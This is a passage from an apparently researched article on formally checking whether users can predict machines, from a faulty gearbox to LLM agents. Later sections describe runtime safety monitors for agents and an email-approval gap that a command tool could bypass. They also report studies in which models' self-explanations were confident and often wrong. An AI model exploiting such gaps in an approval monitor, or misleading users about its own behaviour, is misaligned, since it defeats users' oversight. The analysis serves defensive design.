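An ordinary search returns one sequence that leads to an error as its counterexample, but here no single sequence is likely enough to break a 5 per cent limit. The driver gets the wrong gear on her first risky shift with probability 0.02, on her second after one correct shift with probability 0.0196, and on her third after two correct shifts with probability 0.0192. These three sequences have a combined probability of 5.9 per cent, so the counterexample is the whole set, and an engineer cannot confirm it by driving the car once.

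The highest value can also be too pessimistic. A Markov decision process lets the choice of action depend on the entire state, including parts the user cannot see, so the worst case may involve a driver who always pushes when a hidden condition makes pushing riskiest. A partially observable Markov decision process allows only choices a person could make from what she has seen, but it is much harder to analyse.

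A model's size need not prevent the check. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite a study of the Bluetooth protocol that used models with more than 10¹⁰ states, though those models were unusually regular. They also warn that the analysis can take a lot of computation when the probabilities are very low, as a safety engineer would want them to be.

### What the display changes

The 64 per cent chance of at least one wrong prediction is the same whether or not the car has a gear label. The label affects what happens after the first wrong prediction.

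Suppose a driver has no gear label and believes her manual, which says that a push up from LOW leads to MEDIUM. She pushes up from LOW and the transmission goes to HIGH, but she believes it is in MEDIUM. When she pushes down, it goes to MEDIUM and she believes it is in LOW. When she pushes up again, it goes to HIGH and she believes it is in MEDIUM. Every push after the first works as designed, but the gear she believes she is in stays one too low. A second push down in a row would correct her belief, but after the first she thinks she is already in the lowest gear.

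A driver with the label sees HIGH, corrects her belief, and pushes down twice before the next shift. Her errors do not accumulate. If both drivers shift up 50 times, always starting from what they believe is LOW, and the one without a label gets no other clue, the results are:

| Over 50 up-shifts | With a gear label | Without a gear label |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one wrong prediction | 64% | 64% |
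| Average number of wrong predictions | 1 | 19 |
| Chance of believing in the wrong gear after the last shift | 0 | 64% |

The average for the driver without a label is the sum of 1 − 0.98ᵏ for k from 1 to 50, because she is wrong at shift k if the fault has occurred at or before that shift.

An analyst who limits only the chance of a first wrong prediction would therefore judge these two cars equal. If she counts only pairs in which the driver still has the wrong gear in mind after reading the display, the car with the label gets a perfect score, although its driver is surprised once in fifty shifts. To detect both faults, she has to record the driver's prediction as a separate step between the push and the label, and set one limit for wrong predictions and another for beliefs that stay wrong.

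### User models that contain probabilities

The manual could also state correctly that a push up from LOW leads to MEDIUM 98 times out of 100. The driver's user model is then probabilistic, and her belief about the machine is a distribution over its states instead of a single state.

Knowing about the fault gives her a reason to check, but MEDIUM is still her best guess, so she makes the same wrong prediction as a driver who has never heard of it. If she has no label and knows the odds, she can also work out how far to trust her own count. From the 35th up-shift on, the chance that her count is still right is below one half, and HIGH is the better guess.

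Indirect signs can correct such a belief only partly. Imagine that the engine sounds lower than usual after nine in ten shifts into HIGH, and after one in ten shifts into MEDIUM. The driver shifts up from LOW and hears the lower sound. The probability that she is in HIGH is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.16.

A driver who reasons perfectly will still believe she is in MEDIUM, because correct shifts are so much more common that they produce most of the lower sounds. An ordinary user model cannot represent this sign, because the sign is neither an observed nor an unobserved event.

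A hidden Markov model can represent a machine that moves at random between states the user cannot see, where each state produces visible signs with its own probabilities. Janssen, Boyle and colleagues (2019), in *A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, use one to describe what people may believe about the mode of a partly automated car. They point out that a car built for one level of automation can still switch between several modes, so describing the car only by its level leaves out the confusion those switches can cause.

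Once a belief is spread over several states, the analyst also needs a new definition of an error. In *A Formal Approach to the Analysis of Human-Machine Interaction with Fuzzy Logic*, Cui (2024) defines a "Dominant Error State" as one in which the state the user thinks most likely is not the actual one. Her example is a gearshift, introduced by Fiat Chrysler in the mid-2010s, that springs back to the centre after every movement. Drivers could not tell from its position which gear they had selected, and after numerous accidents the company recalled more than 1.1 million vehicles. Using her program, Cui found that a driver who moves the lever up once from neutral may believe the car is in park when it is in reverse.

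The grades of belief in this model are not probabilities. They start at 1.0 for park, 0.2 for neutral and 0.01 each for reverse and drive, which add up to 1.22. The gearshift is deterministic, and only the driver's beliefs are vague. The program also samples random sequences instead of searching all of them, and a model checker is still future work. It ran 1,000 sequences of ten events in 25 seconds. An error that occurs once in 100,000 events would have only about a one in ten chance of appearing in such a run.

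### How far apart two probabilistic models are

An exact comparison between a probabilistic machine and a probabilistic manual is too strict. If the manual gives a probability as 0.97 and the machine's is 0.98, a yes-or-no equivalence test rejects the manual, just as it would reject one with the gears reversed. A distance measure shows how far apart the manual and the machine are.

The simplest measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of outcomes. For one shift, a manual that gives MEDIUM a probability of 0.97 is at a distance of 0.01 from the transmission, and a manual that gives it a probability of 1 is at a distance of 0.02. Over 50 shifts, the second manual implies that every shift will reach MEDIUM, but the probability of this is 0.36. The distance is therefore 0.64, which is the probability that at least one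 shift won't reach MEDIUM.

Computer scientists have extended this idea to whole state machines with bisimulation metrics. Two states are at distance zero if they behave the same way with the same probabilities, and the distance grows with differences in what they can lead to. These metrics often give later events less weight. If all events counted equally and the number of steps were unlimited, any difference in the odds for a shift that the driver repeats forever would push the total variation distance to its maximum of 1, because one could tell from a long enough record which odds had produced it.

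A small distance means the manual is accurate, but the user may still be unable to predict the machine. A manual with the correct odds is at distance zero, yet its reader still gets one shift in fifty wrong. A fair coin also has a perfect probabilistic manual, and no machine with two outcomes is harder to predict. Distance can replace the test of whether the manual is right, but the designer needs a separate limit on how often the best possible prediction fails.

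### Probabilistic models of people in verification

In most published work, the probabilities describe what people do. Wagner gave an early method for computing, with model-checking tools, the probability that somebody using a computer will send confidential information to the wrong person. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe several later studies:

- Researchers extracted typical habits of diabetes patients with insulin pumps from clinical data. The analysis indicated that switching to a different pattern of behaviour could significantly improve a patient's control of blood sugar.
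- Another group turned expert estimates of working conditions in a pharmacy into rates of human error, and used them to assess the pharmacy's procedures and possible alternatives.
- A third inferred Markov chains from the logs of an app with thousands of users, then tested hypotheses about how people used it.

Some models also include what a person thinks. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a robot working under human supervision has to decide when to ask for assistance. The paper models the supervisor's trust as a hidden state in a partially observable Markov decision process, and uses 33 sequences of recorded behaviour to estimate how that trust changes. Participants also reported their trust after each cleared shelf, but their answers were not used to fit the model. "Trust" here therefore means the hidden quantity that best accounts for people's actions, which may differ from what they would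 report.

*A Probabilistic Mental Model for Estimating Disruption*, by Hui, Partridge and Boutilier, comes closer to addressing adequacy. It studies software that rearranges itself to suit its user and so disrupts her understanding of how it works. Two experiments with 48 participants were used to estimate how much this disruption hinders users, which a limit on probability does not measure. Software could use the estimate to weigh the disruption against the time a change would save.

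Askarpour (2020), in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*, argues that the main difficulty in finding the probabilities for such models is collecting enough data. Position data from phones may show a worker crossing a room but not handing a part to a robot, and error rates from one workplace may not hold in another. Wang and Pinto found that the formal models of people in their survey generally lacked support for uncertainty.

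These studies could replace the worst case in the transmission calculation with real figures for how often drivers shift. The calculation would still lack a tested account of what drivers expect from a gearbox that sometimes fails.

### Who should set the limit

The acceptable probability is an input to a model checker, so people have to choose it by other means. Industry has a precedent in safety integrity levels, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe as specifying acceptable probabilities or rates of failure. Technical standards for safety-critical systems, some of them mandatory, build on these levels. In one early application, researchers checked two airbag designs against such standards and identified the causes of the violations.

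Those limits apply to equipment that fails, whereas a user's wrong prediction may do no harm. An unexpected gear is a nuisance on an empty road but may cause a crash on an icy bend. The state machine does not model the road, so people who can estimate the harm have to set the limit. A manufacturer can make that estimate but has a financial interest in the result. Askarpour notes that engineers could save money by leaving out an expensive safeguard against a hazard that a person's behaviour would cause with a probability far below 0.001 per cent. That may be sensible, but the person exposed to the hazard is not the one who saves the money. This is a reason for a regulator or standards body to set the limit before anyone runs the calculation, with separate figures for different confusions.

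The limit also has to specify how many shifts and cars it covers. The faulty transmission would pass a 5 per cent limit on each shift but fail the same limit on any three shifts taken together. A limit that protects one driver may still permit many accidents across a fleet. If a million cars each shift up from LOW 50 times a day, a fault rate of 0.1 per cent produces 50,000 wrong gears daily.

Making a fault rarer does not reduce the danger in proportion either. Wang and Pinto report that people miss a larger share of an automated system's failures when the system is more reliable, an effect researchers have called complacency. If an engineer made the wrong gear ten times rarer, and drivers became ten times more likely to overlook the label, the same number of errors would go unnoticed.

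## Can the check work on a learned AI system?

The faulty transmission behaved randomly, but it had only three states and the engineer knew the odds of each shift. Learned systems, such as the image recogniser in an automated car or the language model behind a chatbot, learn their behaviour from data. Nobody writes down their states or the odds of moving between them, so an analyst who wants to run the check has to find something to use as the machine model.

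### Compatible representations

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties that a system of people and AI should have if people are to remain morally responsible for what it does. One property, close to what the check tests, is that people and AI agents have "appropriate and mutually compatible representations" of the system, its surroundings and each other's abilities and limits. Their example of a failure is a driver who believes that her automated car has control, while the car operates as though she does.

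An analyst could apply the check directly to the car that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe, which shows a message and sounds a loud signal when it needs the driver to take over, but does not monitor her. Suppose the software hands over control as soon as it gives the signal. If the analyst counts the signal as an observed event, the machine model and the user model move together from CAR DRIVES to DRIVER DRIVES, and the search finds no fault. If the analyst allows for a driver who misses the signal, the search reaches the pair (DRIVER DRIVES, CAR DRIVES) after one event, which means nobody is steering.

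The learned part of this car recognises objects and predicts how they will move, so it affects when the signal comes. The driver cannot foresee the timing, but she does not trigger the signal, so full control requires only that she be ready for it at any time.

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues draw on research into teamwork and shared control. None of their 101 references is by Degani, Heymann, Rushby or Combéfis. They leave metrics and algorithms to each application, so offer no general test that would show two representations to be incompatible.

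No published study appears to have run a learned system in step with a model of its users' expectations and searched for error states and blocking states. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking as an Oracle* (Gross et al., 2026) probably comes closest. It combines a formal model of an agent's surroundings with a fixed policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, to form a Markov chain. A model checker can analyse this chain, and the results serve as the correct answers for testing language models that explain the agent's behaviour. An explanation is a kind of manual, so this comes close to checking a manual against a machine. But the method requires a written model of the surroundings, and it tests the explanation rather than the predictions a reader would make from it.

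### What a learned system lacks

A network does have states in one sense. A recurrent network's memory is a list of numbers that it carries from one input to the next. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) points out that such a network is a finite-state machine when a computer runs it, because the computer stores each number with finite precision. If the memory holds 15 numbers of 32 bits each, the network has up to 2⁴⁸⁰ states, or about 3 × 10¹⁴⁴. The infusion pump's settings had 10³⁵ combinations, which was already far too many to search. Most language models are transformers, which have no such memory and work from all the preceding text at every step. Their state is in effect the whole conversation, and the number of possible conversations grows with every word.

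The check also needs a complete list of the machine's events. The transmission had four kinds of event, but an AI agent, meaning a language model connected to tools such as a file system or a web browser, does not come with such a list. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a programmer who believes that her coding agent cannot read the files named in .gitignore. That file tells version-control software which files to leave out of the shared copy of a project, but it does not necessarily restrict the agent, so she may send private data to another company without knowing it. An analyst who shared her belief would leave the event "agent reads a private file" out of the machine model, and the search would find nothing wrong.

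*VIGIL* (2026), a system for testing agents' runs against written rules, handles the open list by collecting the actions, argument names and values from each run. This is enough to judge a completed run, but a user who wants to know what the agent might do next needs the list beforehand.

Even a complete formal model of a learned system would go out of date. Rushby reran his search after every change to the MD-88 autopilot, because a repair could make another prediction fail. Retraining a language model may change its behaviour in ways that nobody can list, so an analyst would not know which parts of the formal model to correct. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that some systems keep learning while people use them.

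The user model is no easier to obtain. Degani and colleagues could start from the airliner's training manual, but no manual lists what a chatbot will reply. Researchers have tried to draw out people's ideas of AI systems through interviews, thinking aloud, rating scales, prediction tests, drawings and card sorting. Sanchez and colleagues warn that the results are hard to compare because each method rests on different assumptions about what a mental model is. A typical user may believe that her chatbot is good with dates and cautious about medicine. This belief may be useful to her, but it has no states or transitions that the check could step through alongside a model of the machine.

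### Extracting a state machine from a network

One way to get the missing machine model is to extract it from the network. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a simple procedure for recurrent networks. A program feeds in sequences of symbols and records the network's memory after each sequence. Each distinct memory is a state, and an arrow leads from one state to another if a symbol takes the network from the first memory to the second. Two sequences that produce the same memory lead to the same state, because any later symbol will have the same effect after both. A network that has perfectly learned to track whether it has received an odd number of ones needs only two states.

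On tasks as small as this, the extracted machines can be very accurate. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) reports 100 per cent fidelity on two sets of toy languages, meaning that the machine and the network always gave the same answers. The paper leaves real-world tasks for later work.

In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) applied L*, the algorithm Combéfis used to learn user models, to transformers. They trained three single-layer transformers on each of seven languages made of zeros and ones. The training sequences were 32 symbols long and the test sequences 100. For five of the seven languages, L* recovered exactly the intended state machine from all three transformers.

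Two of their results are worrying for anyone who would use the extracted machine in the check. One involves a language that describes a world of three squares in a row, where each symbol is a move left or right. The transformer has to predict which square the moves lead to. L* returned the correct three-square machine every time, yet in the last ten positions of the long sequences the transformers gave the wrong square about 5 per cent of the time. The extracted machine was the one the designers had intended, without the transformers' mistakes, so a check based on it could pass and the transformer would still surprise the user.

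The other result concerns parity, the task of tracking whether the number of ones is odd, which the transformers failed to learn for long sequences. There the extracted machine matched the transformer's late answers 49.6 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing between two possible answers. Extraction therefore worked best on networks that had learned a simple rule, which users could have been given directly, and failed on the network whose behaviour nobody could have guessed. Adriaensen and Maene also note that confirming a proposed machine exactly, as L* requires, is generally intractable for a neural network, so they compare the proposal with an approximation of the network instead.

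Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, tested extraction where the right answer was random but known. He generated sequences from a machine that moved at random between four hidden states, and trained small transformers to predict the next symbol until they were close to the best possible predictor. He then grouped their internal activity into four clusters and estimated the odds of moving between them. The table gives the mismatch between the recovered odds and the true ones, where 0 would be perfect:

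| How much the symbols reveal about the hidden state | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Some | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Little | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the last row, the method recovered nothing, although the transformers predicted the symbols almost as well as possible. A network can evidently predict well without containing a state machine that this kind of analysis can find. In the first row, the method did well, but it did nearly as well on a transformer that had learned nothing, so the recovered machine is not evidence of what training produced.

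Extraction is more promising when the result replaces the network. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a recurrent network by trial and error to choose actions in a simulated world that it can only partly observe. They then sample its behaviour and fit a small controller to it. The controller has a finite set of memory states n. For each memory state and observation z, it has odds δ for the next action and odds η for the next memory state. The world moves from s to s′ after action a with probability T(s′ | s, a). Running the two together gives a Markov chain over pairs, much like the composite model:

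P((s, n) → (s′, n′)) = η(n′ | n, z) × Σₐ δ(a | n, z) T(s′ | s, a).

A model checker can calculate exactly how well the controller performs in this chain. They say this calculation is generally intractable for the network itself, so researchers have to estimate its performance by simulation.

The exact result applies to the controller, not directly to the network. Similarly, *Differentiable Exact Learning* proves that extracted controllers are equivalent to a target machine, but the proofs carry over to the network only under additional conditions. A designer can avoid this problem by installing the controller instead of the network, which gives an exact machine model to check against a manual. Hudák and colleagues report that such controllers often perform about as well as the networks. Their method requires a complete model of the world, with fixed lists of observations and actions, so it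 cannot be used on a general-purpose chatbot.

### Building a model from logged runs

For agents based on language models, researchers have mostly recorded what the agent does without analysing its network. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this with a simulated household robot. One safety rule is that the robot must not stay out of the kitchen for more than a set time while the stove is on. *ProbGuard* describes each moment by three yes-or-no facts taken from the rule, which allow at most eight states: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time has run out. It then estimates the probability of moving from one state to another by counting how often the robot did so. In the paper's example, the stove was off and the robot was in the kitchen 184 times, and in 31 of those cases the robot turned the stove on next, so the estimated probability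 is 31/184, or about 17 per cent.

The result is a Markov chain, which PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, uses to calculate the probability that the robot will stay safe. When this probability falls below a threshold, a monitor adds a warning to the robot's instructions or stops the robot. Without the monitor, 40.6 per cent of runs were unsafe and the robot completed 59.4 per cent of its tasks. With warnings at a threshold of 0.9, 14.1 per cent of runs were unsafe and the robot completed 47.7 per cent of its tasks. Stopping the robot at the same threshold cut unsafe runs to 2.6 per cent, but it then completed only 10.4 per cent of its tasks.

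These are good results for a monitor, but they do not make the chain an accurate machine model. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs. To be 95 per cent confident that a calculated probability is within 0.1 of the true one, they would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the robot. With few runs, the odds of events that never occurred are partly guesswork. Wang and colleagues add one imaginary occurrence to every transition that makes sense, so if the robot has been in some state ten times and three next states are possible, a transition that it never made gets a probability of

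(0 + 1) / (10 + 3) ≈ 7.7 per cent.

More runs would improve this figure, but they would not fix a badly chosen set of facts. Suppose the robot usually forgets the stove when somebody interrupts it, and the chain has no fact for interruptions. The chain will then mix runs with and without interruptions and give the wrong odds for both. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee does not cover this kind of error.

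An analyst can at least look for signs that a model of a learned system is inadequate. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a Markov chain to half of an agent's runs and compares its predictions with the other half. It also tests whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves the predictions, which would be a sign that the chain has left something out. On seven controlled sets of runs, the predicted chance of success within a given number of steps was always within about 0.05 of the observed rate. The method has not yet been tested on raw runs from standard agent benchmarks.

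Somebody also has to choose the states. Wang and colleagues take theirs from a safety rule, much as Degani and Heymann take specification classes from a task. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model read the logs, invent categories for the actions and their results, and merge those with the same meaning. An algorithm then builds a Markov chain by combining points in the runs that have similar continuations. The paper tests this on an agent that looks for security weaknesses in test computers, with 20 runs for each computer. The same language model drove the agent and produced the categories. These categories suit an engineer who wants to understand the agent's strategy, but nothing ensures that they separate the outcomes a user cares about.

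In one of their chains, after making the key discovery, the agent finished the job at once in 30 per cent of cases and explored further in the rest. If it made that discovery once in each run, it finished at once in six of the 20 runs, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54 per cent.

None of these chains includes a user. They give the odds that an agent will fail or do harm, but the owner of the household robot may want to know whether it will turn off the stove before it fetches a parcel. An analyst could run the owner's expectations in step with the chain and set a limit on the probability of error states, as for the faulty transmission, but the result would be no more accurate than the chain.

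### Checking only the software around the model

An analyst can also treat the network as a component that might do anything, instead of modelling it. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes formal models of agents in which the language model is a "non-deterministic oracle", meaning that the search has to allow for every answer the model could return. The ordinary software around it still follows rules that programmers wrote.

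Much of that software decides whether an action may go ahead. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that holds each tool call before it takes effect. The monitor computes the next state Δ(s, t) from the current state s and the call t, and a policy then allows or blocks the call. This is a state machine of the kind that Degani and Heymann studied, so the original check applies to it.

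Suppose an office assistant can send emails. Before the assistant sends one, the software displays a box asking the user to approve it. Once she has approved an email, the software lets later ones go without asking, until the approval lapses after a period of inactivity. Nothing on the screen shows whether an approval is in force, so the same request sometimes brings up the box and sometimes does not.

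The user needs to know which will happen, so the specification classes are "will ask" and "will send at once". The table follows two possible user models, each taken from a sentence that might appear on a help page:

| Latest event | What the software will do with the next email | "The assistant asks before every email" | "The assistant asks only before the first email" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ask | Right | Right |
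| The user approves an email | Send at once | Wrong | Right |
| The approval lapses | Ask | Right | Wrong |

Both user models reach an error state. A user who believes the first sentence asks for a draft, expecting to read it in the box, but the email goes out. A user who believes the second sentence asks for an email to be sent and leaves for the day, but the email stays in the box until morning.

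Adding a third sentence would not help, because the fault is in the interface. An approval still in force and one that has lapsed look the same on the screen but lead to different classes. An indicator showing whether an approval is in force would fix this. The designer could also make the software ask every time, which would make the first sentence true but show users more boxes. People who see many boxes may stop reading them, and the check cannot detect that.

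With the indicator, the result holds whatever the language model does. The analyst lets it request an email at any moment, and the search still finds no state in which the indicator shows "will ask" and an email goes out without a box. A new version of the language model would not change the result if the permission software stayed the same.

The result depends on a closed list of tools. Suppose the assistant also has a tool that runs commands on the computer, and one of these commands can send an email. If commands are approved separately from emails, an email can be sent while the indicator shows "will ask". The box for a command might show only "Run a command?", so in the check's terms one sign masks every possible command. The analyst can rule this out by removing the tool, having the monitor inspect what each command does, or cutting off the computer's other routes to the mail server.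 All three are changes to ordinary software, and a search can test them if the model includes everything a command can do.

The check also leaves out what most people want to predict about an assistant, such as whether it will write to the right person and what it will say. *VeriPlan* (2025) addresses a small part of this for planning tasks. Users state their own rules, and a model checker tests whether a plan written by a language model satisfies them. The user still cannot predict the plan, but she can expect any plan that passes to obey her rules. Bredereke and Lankenau's refinement test accepts this modest kind of expectation, though how useful it is depends on the rules she lists.

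### Testing whether people can predict a model

Researchers can also skip the formal models and ask people to predict what the system will do. Researchers who study explanations call this a test of counterfactual simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase version. The predictor first sees a question, the model's answer and a new question about the same material, and guesses the model's answer to the new question. The predictor then guesses again after seeing the model's explanation of its first answer. The explanations are useful if the second guesses are right more often than the first.

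For example, a language model that handles refunds might refund a £30 purchase without a receipt and explain that small purchases do not need one. The predictor then has to guess what the model will do with an £80 purchase. The explanation serves as the manual, and the test directly measures how well the predictor can anticipate the model's behaviour, which can only be inferred from the formal check. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both human participants and language models as predictors.

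The results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of themselves helped predict leading models' behaviour in seven domains. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five language models of varying strength to predict the behaviour of two models, and found no benefit from the two models' ordinary explanations. When the researchers trained the two models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. The paper suggests that its results may differ from the positive findings because the tasks differ. If a learned system writes its own manual, a reader could therefore predict its behaviour less well with the manual than without it.

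A test of this kind can support a numerical claim. Suppose that a user's predictions are wrong at least 1 per cent of the time. The chance that she gets n independent predictions in a row right is then at most 0.99ⁿ, and

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495.

If a user makes 299 predictions without an error, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that her error rate is below 1 per cent, which is why the rule of thumb is about 300 error-free trials. If she makes one mistake, the tester needs 473 trials in total. At the same confidence, showing an error rate below one in a thousand takes 2,995 error-free trials, and below one in a million about three million.

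The bound holds only for situations like those in the test, occurring in the same proportions. Suppose the office assistant's approval has lapsed unnoticed in one request out of 1,000, and a user who believes the second help-page sentence predicts everything else correctly. The chance that 299 trials include no such request is 0.999²⁹⁹, or about 74 per cent, so she would probably make no errors in the test. A search finds the fault after two events. The test can show that her errors are rare, but not that she is wrong every time an approval lapses.

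Trials with the same person are not independent either, because she learns from each answer. Testing 300 people once each avoids this, but the result describes an average user, and a group that is always wrong could still make up nearly 1 per cent of the population. The trials also have to be repeated for each new version of the model.

### The argument over formal guarantees

Hudák and colleagues argue that networks trained by trial and error need exact evaluation before people can use them in safety-critical settings. Without it, they say, these networks are restricted to games and to uses where weaker assurances are enough, in which they include language models. Wang and colleagues want formal safety constraints to be as standard in agents as data types are in other software. Data types let a compiler reject some faulty programs before anyone runs them. With *VeriPlan*, users no longer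 have to compare every plan with their rules by hand.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues doubt that much can be guaranteed about AI systems. They argue that these systems act in an open world, so nobody can predict precisely how people and AI will behave together over time. Probabilistic guarantees on outcomes may not hold in real applications, and the moral reasons that a system should respect are hard to measure, partly because people disagree about them. People therefore have to judge in context whether a system stays within its proper limits, which is "not a binary check", and they may judge that it should not be used at all.

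Part of this disagreement comes from considering different properties. Ordinary software can intercept outgoing email, so the openness of the world does not affect "no email goes out without approval" as long as every route to the mail server passes through the monitor. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' other main example is software that scores job applicants from video interviews. An employer needs to predict whether it will prefer competent people, but the meaning of competence, especially in skills such as teamwork, varies with the job and is open to dispute. An analyst could check whether the software passes everyone above the threshold score, but not whether it tells competent applicants from incompetent ones until somebody had decided which applicants count as competent.
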